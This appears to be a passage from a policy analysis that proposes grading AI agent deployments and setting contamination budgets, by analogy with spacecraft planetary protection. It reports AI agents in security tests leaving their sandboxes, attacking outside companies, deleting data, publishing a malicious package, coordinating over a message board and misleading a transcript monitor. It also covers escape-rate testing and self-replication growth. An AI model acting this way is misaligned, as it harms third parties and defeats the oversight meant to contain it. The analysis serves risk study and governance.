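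AISI then replayed the scenario to check whether the model had misunderstood its situation. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This makes it less convincing to excuse the same model's behavior in Anthropic's tests by saying it thought they were simulations, though the tasks were different. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

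### Contact without a lasting population

The contamination formula for spacecraft treats a microbe's arrival and its growth separately, and the 2026 incidents correspond to arrival. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents acted on outside systems while their models ran on computers that the companies or their partners controlled. Neither company has described a model copying its weights to an outside machine and continuing to run there. Once OpenAI traced the activity, it could stop the agents by ending the tests.

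Populations of AI agents have so far grown only in test networks. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported one sustaining itself on the open internet. Of RepliBench's four abilities, long-term survival has the least evidence. The Toronto worm ran for a week on machines that nobody was trying to clean. On the open internet, an agent would have to find vulnerable machines among many protected ones and spread faster than owners removed it.

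The lack of reports is only moderately reassuring. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to understand that agents on its own computers were reaching the internet, and Anthropic overlooked one incident for about three months despite having complete records. A slow population of agents on neglected TV boxes would have no developer watching it and could go unnoticed for longer while it was small.

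## Could agent deployments be graded by the systems they might touch?

COSPAR grades a space mission by its destination and the kind of contact it will make there. AI companies mostly grade the model instead, by what it can do, an approach they took partly from laboratories that handle dangerous microbes.

### Biosafety levels and AI Safety Levels

American laboratories that work with microbes use four biosafety levels. At level 1, staff work at open benches with organisms that do not normally make healthy adults ill. At level 2, which covers common causes of disease such as Salmonella, they restrict access and use ventilated cabinets for any step that might release droplets into the air. Level 3 is for organisms that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and requires inward airflow and two sets of self-closing doors. At level 4, for viruses such as Ebola,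 staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or handle the viruses inside fully enclosed cabinets.

The biosafety level depends on the procedure and on how much is known, as well as on the organism. Staff may examine a patient's sample for tuberculosis at level 2 but need level 3 to grow the bacterium, because a culture contains far more of it. A newly discovered close relative of a level 4 virus starts at level 4 until scientists know enough to move it down, much as an Icy World starts in a strict class. The laboratory's surroundings matter much less, because the laboratory is meant to let nothing out. An agent that books flights or repairs software has to act on outside systems to be useful, so its grade must take those systems into account.

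Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on biosafety levels in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy matched levels of ability with the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

Anthropic has since moved away from levels. In March 2025 it concluded that its thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses levels only as names for safeguards already in use. For more capable future models, the company found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and now asks what argument a developer should be able to make that the risk is low.

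That is a fair warning to anyone who wants to sort agents into classes. But relying on arguments also has a weakness. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. COSPAR gets some of the benefit of both methods by using the category to set the default and letting a team argue for lighter treatment. Agent classes could work the same way.

### Is self-replication still a threshold?

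Neither Anthropic's July 2026 policy nor OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets a threshold for self-replication, although both companies once gave it more weight.

Anthropic originally treated an AI model's early ability to replicate and adapt as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 it replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint" because it had decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not call for level 3 protection. Reaching the checkpoint prompts more testing and faster preparation but does not automatically raise the safeguards. Version 3.4 of its policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for the automation of research, and one for sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings.

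The sabotage threshold depends partly on where the AI works, which makes it the closest of the four to planetary protection. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Anthropic expects such systems to appear first inside AI companies and later in government. A population of agents on neglected TV boxes would have no such access and might cross none of the four thresholds.

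OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High threshold in one of them needs safeguards before release, and a model that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. Replication used to fall under a broader category, model autonomy, but in 2025 OpenAI moved it to a list of research categories, which it studies without setting thresholds.

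OpenAI's definition covers only the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown and acquire resources, to the point of causing severe harm, without using abilities from the tracked categories. The agents in the Palisade and Toronto experiments spread by breaking into machines, so OpenAI would presumably assess similar agents under cybersecurity, which is one of those categories.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes Astra, the company's strongest model, as its first to reach Critical, the top level of that category. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the Preparedness Framework was under revision, but the September announcement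 still linked to the 2025 version. A separate OpenAI governance document for regulators covers loss of control and builds on the framework.

Other companies offer little more on this point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the paper called the measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped". It assessed written commitments, which may differ from practice, and it predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

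Developers have good reason to grade the model, because they can test it before release but cannot inspect every place where a customer might use it. But the testing is getting harder. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that confidently ruling out one of its research-automation thresholds had become increasingly difficult, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. An agent's surroundings are easier to inspect, since an auditor can list its passwords, tools and network connections. The list may still be wrong, as when Anthropic wrongly believed its test environment had no internet access.

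### Grading by permission and reach

Several proposals from 2026 grade the deployment as well as the model. The simplest comes from *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity. It would have each firm keep a register of its agents and rate them on autonomy (the number of steps between human checks), reversibility (how far anyone can undo the damage) and blast radius (how much the agent can reach when it fails). An agent that makes irreversible payments with little review belongs in a different tier from one that drafts internal memos, even if both run on the same model.

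Nagaraj and Lee also argue that no amount of monitoring or repair makes up for an agent's power to cause irreversible harm. Suppose, using their illustrative figures, that an agent causes an irreversible loss of at least $50,000 in 0.59 per cent of its tasks. Those tasks make up 59 per cent of the worst 1 per cent, so the average loss in that group is at least $29,500. A firm that limits this average to $2,500 cannot meet its limit by getting better at fixing smaller mistakes. It has to deny the agent permission to take the irreversible step, or send that step through a separate system with its own authorisation.

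The proof assumes that review cannot stop the irreversible action. That assumption fails when a person approves each payment before it goes out, at least while that person is paying attention. The argument is strongest for agents that act faster than anyone can check their actions.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ExxonMobil, grades each agent from C1 to C5 on what it can do and from A1 to A5 on what the company allows it to do. The capability grade caps the permission grade, which reviewers then lower until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at A1, the company does not deploy the agent in that form. At A3, the agent may act, but each action needs human approval, a way to reverse it, or some other means of limiting the harm. A coding agent that commits changes to a source-control repository can meet that condition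 because the earlier version remains, but an agent that sends commands to a chemical process cannot.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), designed for agents that organisations build themselves, scores twelve features from 1 to 3. A single 3 or the highest level of autonomy puts the agent in the top tier, so that several harmless features cannot offset a dangerous one. The framework also calculates an average, but as written the average never changes the tier. An average of 1.5, the threshold for the middle tier, requires at least one score of 2 or more, and that score already lifts the agent out of the bottom tier.

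The rule is cautious but coarse. Long-term memory and access to another organisation's systems each score a 3, so an assistant that remembers its user's preferences from month to month falls in the same tier as an agent with full authority to carry out transactions.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three tiers governing who may use an AI system, from open educational models to frontier systems available only to vetted organisations. Each system is assigned a tier on four axes (capability, autonomy, domain, and intended use together with safety record), and the highest tier applies. The domain axis names biological design, control of critical infrastructure, defence, aviation, financial market operations and mass communication. Of the published schemes, this comes closest to a list of sensitive targets. But it covers only the domains a system specialises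 in or is designed to work in, not those it might enter by mistake.

| Scheme | Features of the agent | Features of the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dangerous abilities | Access to sensitive assets, for one threshold |
| OpenAI | Dangerous abilities | None in the thresholds |
| Nagaraj and Lee | Steps between human checks | Reversibility and reachable scope |
| Zheng and colleagues | Ability, which caps permission | Impact and reversibility, judged case by case |
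| Liu and colleagues | Autonomy, memory, power over other agents | Systems reached, sensitivity of data, scale of harm |
| Toh and Jain | Capability, autonomy, safety record | Domain of use |

COSPAR begins with a graded list of destinations, and none of these schemes has one. Under the TrustX framework, for example, a weather website and a hospital both count simply as third-party systems.

### What agent classes could look like

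A list of sensitive zones would have to cover two kinds of danger. Errors in hospitals and power grids can injure people before anyone can correct them. Software registries, the public libraries from which programmers download ready-made code, can spread an error widely, since thousands of machines may install a bad package within hours. Payment systems pose both dangers, because many transfers are hard to recall and money can buy an agent more computing power. Accounts that control rented data-centre chips also belong on the list, because a copied model could run on those chips.

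The type of contact matters as much as the target. An agent *reads* when it retrieves information and *writes* when it creates or changes data, which includes sending a message. It *executes* when it runs code or operates equipment on the target, and *spends* when it commits money or paid resources such as computing time.

The following table is an illustration that nobody has adopted or tested, and its boundaries are matters of judgement. Class 1 is the lightest and class 4 the strictest.

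| Most sensitive target | Read | Write | Execute | Spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own workspace, with backups | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary outside systems, such as public websites and shops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Sensitive zones, such as software registries, hospitals, power grids and payment systems | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

An agent takes the highest class that any of its contacts requires. Each class adds safeguards to those of the classes below it:

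| Class | Added safeguards |
|---|---|
| 1 | A named operator, a log that the agent cannot alter, a limit on the rate of requests, and a way to stop the agent |
| 2 | A list of permitted destinations, passwords that expire, and a tested way to undo each kind of change |
| 3 | Outside testing before release, live monitoring by someone able to stop the agent, and human approval for anything irreversible |
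| 4 | Consent from the target's owner, independent review of the safety argument, and a separate system or person to carry out any irreversible step |

The rule for irreversible steps in class 4 follows Nagaraj and Lee. Independent testing and stop controls also appear in the TrustX framework, though Liu and colleagues list a kill switch only from their middle tier upward. Requiring one for every agent makes sense because an operator who keeps the weights can provide it easily.

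### Four deployments

A research agent that reads public websites and writes a summary for its user falls into class 1, whereas the TrustX framework, read literally, would put it in the top tier because it reaches third-party systems. The lighter class is reasonable only if software outside the agent blocks everything except reading. An instruction not to post anything is a much weaker safeguard, since a web page can contain hidden text telling the agent to post.

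Even reading a web page involves more contact than a spacecraft's flyby, because the agent has to send a request, which can carry private data out. In OpenAI's tests, agents used a service for downloading software packages as a message board.

A coding agent that publishes packages is harder to place. It belongs in class 4, even though it only writes to the registry, which suggests class 3. Other people's computers run what it has written, so it is in effect executing code on machines it never contacted. Someone can reverse a commit in a private repository, but withdrawing a published package does not remove it from the machines that have already installed it. The comparison Zheng and colleagues draw between code and chemical plants depends on this difference.

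The developer could lower the agent's class by changing its job. If the agent prepares the package, and a person or separate service checks and publishes it, the agent writes only to the developer's repository. The class 4 safeguards then apply to the publishing step, where the danger is, much as a rover team may sterilise only the parts that will touch a Special Region.

A purchasing agent that orders office supplies with a company card spends money at ordinary shops, which puts it in class 3. Each order passes through a payment system, but the agent has no power over that system. An agent that can send transfers from the company's main bank account has some of that power, so it belongs in class 4. The table ignores how much money an agent can spend, which is a serious omission. An agent with a $50 prepaid card can do less harm than one with a $5 million credit line, so a working standard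 would need spending limits within each class.

The last deployment is a security-testing agent that attacks practice machines inside a sandbox. It runs code only in its operator's workspace, so the table puts it in class 2. But agents doing this kind of work broke into outside companies in 2026. The table fails here because it grades deployments by the contact the operator intends.

### An agent chooses its route

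The main objection to borrowing COSPAR's categories is that an agent's path is harder to predict than a spacecraft's. After launch, gravity and limited fuel determine where a probe can go, so engineers can calculate its chance of hitting Mars. An agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. It may follow a link, find a password or read a message from another agent, so nobody can list all its possible routes in advance.

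A more basic difference than the number of routes is that a failed spacecraft drifts, while an agent that gets out of its sandbox heads for whatever would help with its task. Europa's possible habitability doesn't make a spacecraft more likely to hit it. OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face for clues to the scoring, although nobody had told them to target it, as OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms. Systems that hold valuable data, money or computing power are useful for many tasks, so the most sensitive targets may also be among the most likely.

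An agent's route to a system can also change after the agent is graded. A Mars lander carries the same instruments throughout its journey, but an operator can give an agent a new tool or model in an afternoon. Liu and colleagues call for a fresh assessment after any change in an agent's capabilities, tools or setting, and Nagaraj and Lee treat a new version of the underlying model as a reason to validate the agent again. A newly published software flaw may also give an agent access to systems it couldn't reach when it was graded.

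An agent's operators can put a gateway between it and the network and check every request, whereas a mission team cannot intercept a probe on its way down. If the gateway allows connections only to a short list of addresses, the agent has something like a fixed trajectory. The objection is therefore strongest when an agent can use the internet freely or is skilled enough to get around the gateway.

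### Grading by what an agent could reach

COSPAR addresses unplanned destinations through its rule on accidental impacts with Mars. The equivalent for agents would be to grade each deployment by the most sensitive system the agent could reach if its isolation failed. Nagaraj and Lee's definition of blast radius already suggests a similar approach.

Such a rule would have classified the security-testing agent sensibly. The tests would have fallen into class 4 because the package service linked OpenAI's sandboxes to the internet, so OpenAI would have needed live monitoring and an independent review of the sandbox before starting. Those measures might not have prevented the attack, but they would have given someone a reason to ask what the package service was connected to.

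OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets different safeguards for each stage: sandboxes during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after public release. Grading agents by the systems they might reach would add a check on the research stage, where the July attack began.

Grading agents by the systems they might touch puts nearly every connected agent in the top class. The internet links the office-supplies agent to hospitals and power companies just as it links the security-testing agent. COSPAR's rule works because most spacecraft cannot get near Mars, so it catches only a few extra missions. If almost every agent needs class 4 safeguards, the grades no longer help anyone decide where to concentrate effort, and operators have a strong incentive to weaken or ignore the requirements. The safeguards are also expensive.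 According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead.

COSPAR limits the burden by excusing Mars orbiters from the cleaning standards for landers if a crash is sufficiently unlikely. There is no comparable probability for agents, so a cruder test is to ask what the agent could reach if any one barrier failed. Engineers in other fields use the same test when they design a system to survive the loss of any single part.

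| Deployment | Intended contact | If all isolation fails | If one barrier fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only research agent | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Coding agent that publishes packages | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Purchasing agent with a card limit | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Security-testing agent with a package service | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The deployments also differ in the last column. If its filter fails, the research agent can post on ordinary websites, but a hospital's login still keeps it out. If a fraudulent shop deceives the purchasing agent, the card limit still caps the loss. The security-testing agent has no second barrier, because its operator chose the model for its skill at breaking into systems. The operator could move that agent to a lower class by running the test on machines with no outside connection.

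Only tested barriers should count, since the isolation Anthropic relied on turned out not to exist. Two barriers also protect less than they seem to if the same weakness defeats both, for instance when an agent steals one password that opens both the sandbox and the network beyond it.

The research and purchasing agents stay in their lower classes only if they run on models that are poor at hacking. A hospital's login may not stop a model such as Astra, and both agents would move up to class 4 if they ran on one. Capability and surroundings cannot be graded separately, because a model's skill determines how much of its surroundings it can reach. As that skill spreads to cheaper models, fewer connected agents will qualify for the lower classes. Their operators would have to show that the gateway itself is unlikely to fail, and they cannot estimate that likelihood by counting barriers.

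## Could AI agents be given a contamination budget?

A contamination budget would limit the expected number of accidents across everything a developer runs, whereas counting barriers helps to judge one deployment at a time. This limit matters because developers run agents far more often than space agencies launch spacecraft. If an agent has a one in a million chance of doing damage each time it runs, a company that runs it a million times a day should expect about one accident a day.

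### The sum for a fleet

The Coleman-Sagan formula for spacecraft can be adapted by replacing microbes with runs, where a run is one attempt at a task from start to finish. As an illustration, a developer could make this calculation for each kind of work its agents do:

E = N × S × R × L

- **E** is the expected number of runs that contaminate an outside system.
- **N** is the number of runs.
- **S** is the chance that a run leaves its permitted scope.
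- **R** is the chance that a run which has left its scope reaches an outside system without authorisation.
- **L** is the chance that a run which has reached such a system causes a lasting change there.

The developer would then add up the results and compare the total with a limit. R and L each apply only to runs that got past the previous stage, because the stages are related. A model clever enough to get around an instruction is probably also good at getting past a firewall, so measuring R on typical agents would underestimate it. Critics of the spacecraft formula raised the same objection about radiation-resistant microbes.

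L depends on what counts as a lasting change. In its fuller account of the 2026 security-test incidents, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records, and that 15 outside machines installed the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 had published. If stolen or deleted data counts, L was close to 1 in these cases. If only a surviving copy of the model counts, none of the runs Anthropic has described would qualify. A sensible policy would set separate limits for the two outcomes and make the limit for surviving copies much lower, because copies can multiply.

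### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

Anthropic's July review provides data for part of the calculation. It found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 2 per 100,000, a rate that covers S and R together. At that rate, a million similar runs would produce about 21 incidents. Three incidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if they were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 4 to 62 incidents per million runs.

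In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to security, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. Anthropic found no other case as severe. The wider search therefore left the incident count unchanged but greatly increased the number of runs used to calculate an incident rate.

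The rate was very different in AISI's July test. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| What is counted | Divided by | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three incidents | 141,006 security-test runs | 21 |
| The six runs involved in them | 141,006 security-test runs | 43 |
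| All four incidents | 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 0.008 |
| AISI's nine runs with unsanctioned actions | 43 security-test runs with internet access | 209,000 |

The counts are not strictly comparable, but most of the difference comes from how often agents had an opportunity to attack. Few of the 481 million transcripts can have involved an agent with both internet access and a reason to attack something online, whereas AISI had deliberately left internet access on. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which an agent had both, but none of these totals measures that.

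None of the rates can serve as a base rate for released products either. The models in these tests ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic found that the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5, a model for general release, would have blocked the three incidents from its first report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that security tests are unusually likely to cause this behaviour because they reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles. All four incidents also took place in environments built by one testing partner and connected to the internet by mistake.

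Those differences suggest that an ordinary product is safer per run, but agents also misbehave in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe evasion of monitoring and severe misrepresentation of success in about 2 per cent of sessions each. Some agents merged code into a project without authorisation, which exceeds their permitted scope, though the damage may stay within the user's own systems. A product with web access can also reach outsiders without any sandbox failure.

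The incident counts are probably too low as well. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the intrusions. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions, compared with about 50 per cent when researchers removed the reasoning.

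### What a clean test can prove

If a developer tests an agent in n independent runs and sees no failures, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. With a failure rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3.

A developer needs about 30,000 runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. A single failure raises the upper bound on that rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs, so the same claim would need roughly 47,000 runs.

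This is practical for a modest claim about one run, but not for a strict limit on a fleet. If a fleet will make a million runs and its total chance of contamination must stay below 1 in 10,000, each run can have at most a 1 in 10 billion chance. Proving that by testing would take 30 billion clean runs, or 30,000 for every run in actual use. A new model would need its own tests, because its predecessor's record is weak evidence of how it will behave.

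Aircraft designers have a similar problem, because regulators expect them to keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion flight hours, a rate no manufacturer could demonstrate with test flights. Designers instead calculate the rate from the reliability of separate parts and from the backups that take over when a part fails. AI developers can analyse a sandbox in roughly this way, but they have no list of parts with known failure rates for the model inside it.

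Runs also differ greatly in length. The run in which Mythos 5 published the malicious package included 1,881 actions. If each action had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an incident, the chance of an incident would be nearly 2 per cent in a run that long, but only 1 in 20,000 in a run of five actions. A test of 30,000 short tasks would therefore be weak evidence about agents that work overnight. Counting actions or hours would be fairer than counting runs, though even an hour of work is more dangerous in some settings than in others.

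### When agents fail together

The 3/n rule requires independent runs, and runs by copies of one model are not independent. In Anthropic's tests, four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company because its web address matched the name of the fictional target. Counting these as four independent failures would exaggerate the evidence about the model's general behaviour. A clean record can mislead in the same way, because a thousand successful runs in one well-sealed sandbox provide little evidence about a sandbox with a different flaw.

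Statisticians correct for this by estimating how many independent runs a test is worth:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs in each environment, and ρ (rho) measures how correlated their results are, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for runs that always succeed or fail together. If a developer has 30,000 clean runs, 100 in each of 300 environments, and ρ is 0.1, they count as about 2,750 independent runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. If ρ is 1, they count as only 300 runs, and the bound is 1 in 100. The correction is rough for rare failures, but it gives developers good reason to test in more environments instead of repeating the same ones.

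A contamination budget would also need to account for flaws that agents share. Suppose a developer runs agents a million times, and each run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure. If the runs are independent, the developer can expect about ten failures and has time to learn from each. If the only danger is a hidden flaw that would make every run fail at once, the expected number is still ten, but the likely result is no failures, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million. Both cases would meet the same limit on expected failures, so the budget would need a second limit on how many runs could fail at once. A developer might meet it by introducing a new model gradually or using different models for different jobs.

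Communication between agents makes the problem worse because one agent's discovery raises the others' chances of failing. OpenAI's agents used their message board to spread the attack on Hugging Face, so a failure rate measured on agents working alone would have been far too low for them. Anthropic's figures don't include this danger because each of its incidents involved a single agent.

Copies also share their training. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with a message board where other agents had left instructions. None of its production models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating did so in 38 per cent of runs. A mistake in training can therefore affect every agent in a fleet, even if each has its own good sandbox.

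### In search of a spore count

For agents, the nearest equivalent to the spore count on a Mars lander would be the share of standard tests in which a model accesses systems it shouldn't.

Anthropic now runs such a test on new models before release. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving agents routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the test, counts 26 kinds of sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait might be a file, a password or a simulated internet service. The instructions may stress urgency, but they never tell or allow the agent to leave the sandbox. A stronger outer sandbox protects real systems.

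The newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series, reached outside or tried to in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios. They used outside resources without reasonable justification in only 0.6 to 1.6 per cent, compared with 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts any use of outside files or credentials at 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 therefore scores anywhere from about 1 per cent to over 20, depending on the definition. For containment, reaching outside is the better measure because it works like a spore count, which includes every spore whether or not it would grow on Mars. It also avoids having to judge whether an agent's justification was reasonable, which a developer might do in its own favour.

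Safeguards can lower the score, much as heating lowers a spore count. Attempts to reach outside fell by 68 to 96 per cent when Anthropic told the model what kind of sandbox it was in and what it was not allowed to touch, and instructed it to stop and report when it lacked permission. Anthropic also gave models a tool for reporting weaknesses and checked each action before carrying it out. With all these measures combined, unjustified use fell to 0.1 per cent for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models. If each model went through about 1,700 independent scenarios, a score of zero would still be consistent with a true rate as high as about 1 in 570. The scenarios are not fully independent, however, because they share 26 kinds of sandbox.

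An instruction also works less reliably than heat. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, the model stopped 90 per cent of the time when researchers inserted a reminder of the task's limits just before a harmful step, but only 40 per cent of the time when they inserted it three turns earlier.

Turning a test score into a real accident rate also requires an estimate of how often agents meet a weakness worth exploiting. If Mythos 5.2 uses outside resources in 3.1 per cent of the runs where it can, and 1 run in 10,000 offers the opportunity, a million runs would produce about three such events. If 1 run in 100 offers it, the number rises to 310. Anthropic recreated the incidents but said it did not know how often the conditions behind them arise in real use. That frequency has the same role here as the probability of growth used to set the Mars spore limits.

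The opportunity is also the easiest part of the calculation to reduce. Anthropic now asks testing partners to check that a sandbox is sealed before each evaluation begins. Halving the number of accidental openings would halve the expected accidents for every model that uses the sandboxes, regardless of its test score.

Spore counts are useful for comparing spacecraft, but which AI agent a standard rates as more dangerous can depend on the test it uses. In Anthropic's recreated security exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of 150 runs and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 27 per cent. In a separate test of ordinary coding and data work, Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often than Mythos 5 (70 per cent against 59 per cent).

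A model may also score low because it has noticed the test, although the error can go in either direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real situations. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentatively that Fable 5.2 cheated less when told that a benchmark was measuring its behaviour.

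The score also leaves out how much harm an agent could do once outside. Anthropic cautions that better behaviour does not necessarily reduce risk, because more capable models are better at finding unexpected ways around restrictions. A weak model that often leaves its sandbox may be less dangerous than a strong one that rarely does. The limit would therefore have to become stricter as models became more capable, unlike the limit for a Mars lander, which counts every spore equally.

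### Numbers or words

Developers usually state the larger risks in words rather than numbers. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic describes the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and says it is "very unlikely" that severe, pervasive misalignment has gone undetected. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is still low, and thinks the company's decisions are usually good. But he calls its assessments of small changes in risk "a function of vibes" and asks what result would have triggered its next biological threshold.

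In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggested that a company might limit how far its model increases the likelihood of a given amount of damage from cybercrime. They considered such risk limits more principled than capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommended using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the latter. They also thought regulators had more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

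The physicist Max Tegmark has urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a very powerful system escapes human control. It is named after Arthur Compton, who recalled that he would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. Compton's colleagues could use the known physics of nuclear reactions to calculate whether an explosion would ignite the atmosphere. No comparable theory predicts what an AI agent will do, so a figure for loss of control would depend much more on judgement.

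The main argument against numerical limits for catastrophes is that testing cannot confirm the tiny probabilities involved, and a precise figure can make a guess look more reliable than it is. The range of rates from the 2026 incidents suggests that a developer needing a favourable number could probably find reasonable-looking assumptions to produce it.

Verbal descriptions of risk have a different weakness in that they cannot be added together. If ten developers each describe their risk as low, the combined risk could be anything from negligible to alarming. A developer could also make a thousand times as many runs and still describe its risk as low, even though the expected number of accidents would rise a thousandfold. With a rough estimate, critics can at least see how the total grows and challenge the assumptions behind the estimate.

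Numerical budgets are more defensible for events common enough to count. A developer could allow, say, five in every million runs to cross a sandbox boundary, and stop the work responsible when it reached that limit. Software companies already do something similar with "error budgets", allowing a service a certain amount of failure and halting risky changes when it reaches the limit. Anthropic stopped all its security tests on 23 July 2026, the day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. A budget would have set the conditions for stopping in advance. It would also force developers to respond to smaller failures that might lead to a disaster, though it would not give the probability of one.

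### Who would divide a common budget?

COSPAR could divide its Mars allowance fairly easily because two countries ran nearly all the planetary missions. AI agents have many more developers, as well as customers who decide how often to run them.

Each way of dividing a common budget would favour some developers over others. Equal shares would suit small developers, shares based on the number of runs would reward companies for expanding, and an auction would favour the richest. Regulators could give more to developers with good records, as NASA did when it raised Viking's allowance after successful Mariner flights. But that would also reward developers for not looking for their own failures.

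If ten developers equally shared a limit of ten intrusions into outside systems a year, Anthropic's four known incidents in 2026 would have been four times its allowance. The chance of any intrusion can't exceed the sum of the developers' separate chances, even when their risks are linked, so adding the shares would still be a cautious way to limit that chance. But the limit would not prevent one faulty testing partner from causing incidents at several companies in the same week.

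Open-weight models fit the scheme badly. A company that keeps its weights private can count the runs and stop them when its share of the budget is used up. After publishing the weights it can do neither, so a regulator would have to count every future run by every user against the company's share at release. Nobody could estimate that number well, and a cautious estimate might use up the whole budget.

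The organisation dividing the budget would also need to see developers' records, since a developer that searched its records less thoroughly would appear to have more of its allowance left. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four known incidents, and the company found it only while preparing files for an outside investigator. In its August post, Anthropic called for the same kind of outside checking when it proposed that the industry coordinate the pace of AI development in a way that outsiders could verify.

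## Could a self-copying agent ever be released safely?

A contamination budget limits how often agents make first contact with outside systems. That is enough when the damage from each contact is limited, as when an agent steals one database, but not when the agent can copy itself. A single copy on a neglected machine might stop running or lead to millions more, so the harm depends mainly on how the number of copies grows after the first escape.

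### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists measure this kind of growth with the reproduction number, R. For an agent, R is the average number of copies each copy makes before something removes it. (It is unrelated to the R in the contamination formulas.) One copy makes R copies on average, those make R², and so on, so the expected total, including the first copy, is 1 + R + R² + R³ + … When R is below 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − R).

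| R | Expected copies in the tenth generation | Expected total, starting from one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 58 | No limit until targets run out or defenders act |

When R is below 1, a budget still works if the regulator multiplies the number of escapes by the average total number of copies per escape, including the original. Five escaped copies a year would lead to about ten copies at an R of 0.5 and about 50 at 0.9. Outcomes would vary widely, though, with most escapes dying out early and a few becoming large outbreaks. If each copy's number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent chance events, the total from one escape at an R of 0.9 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30.

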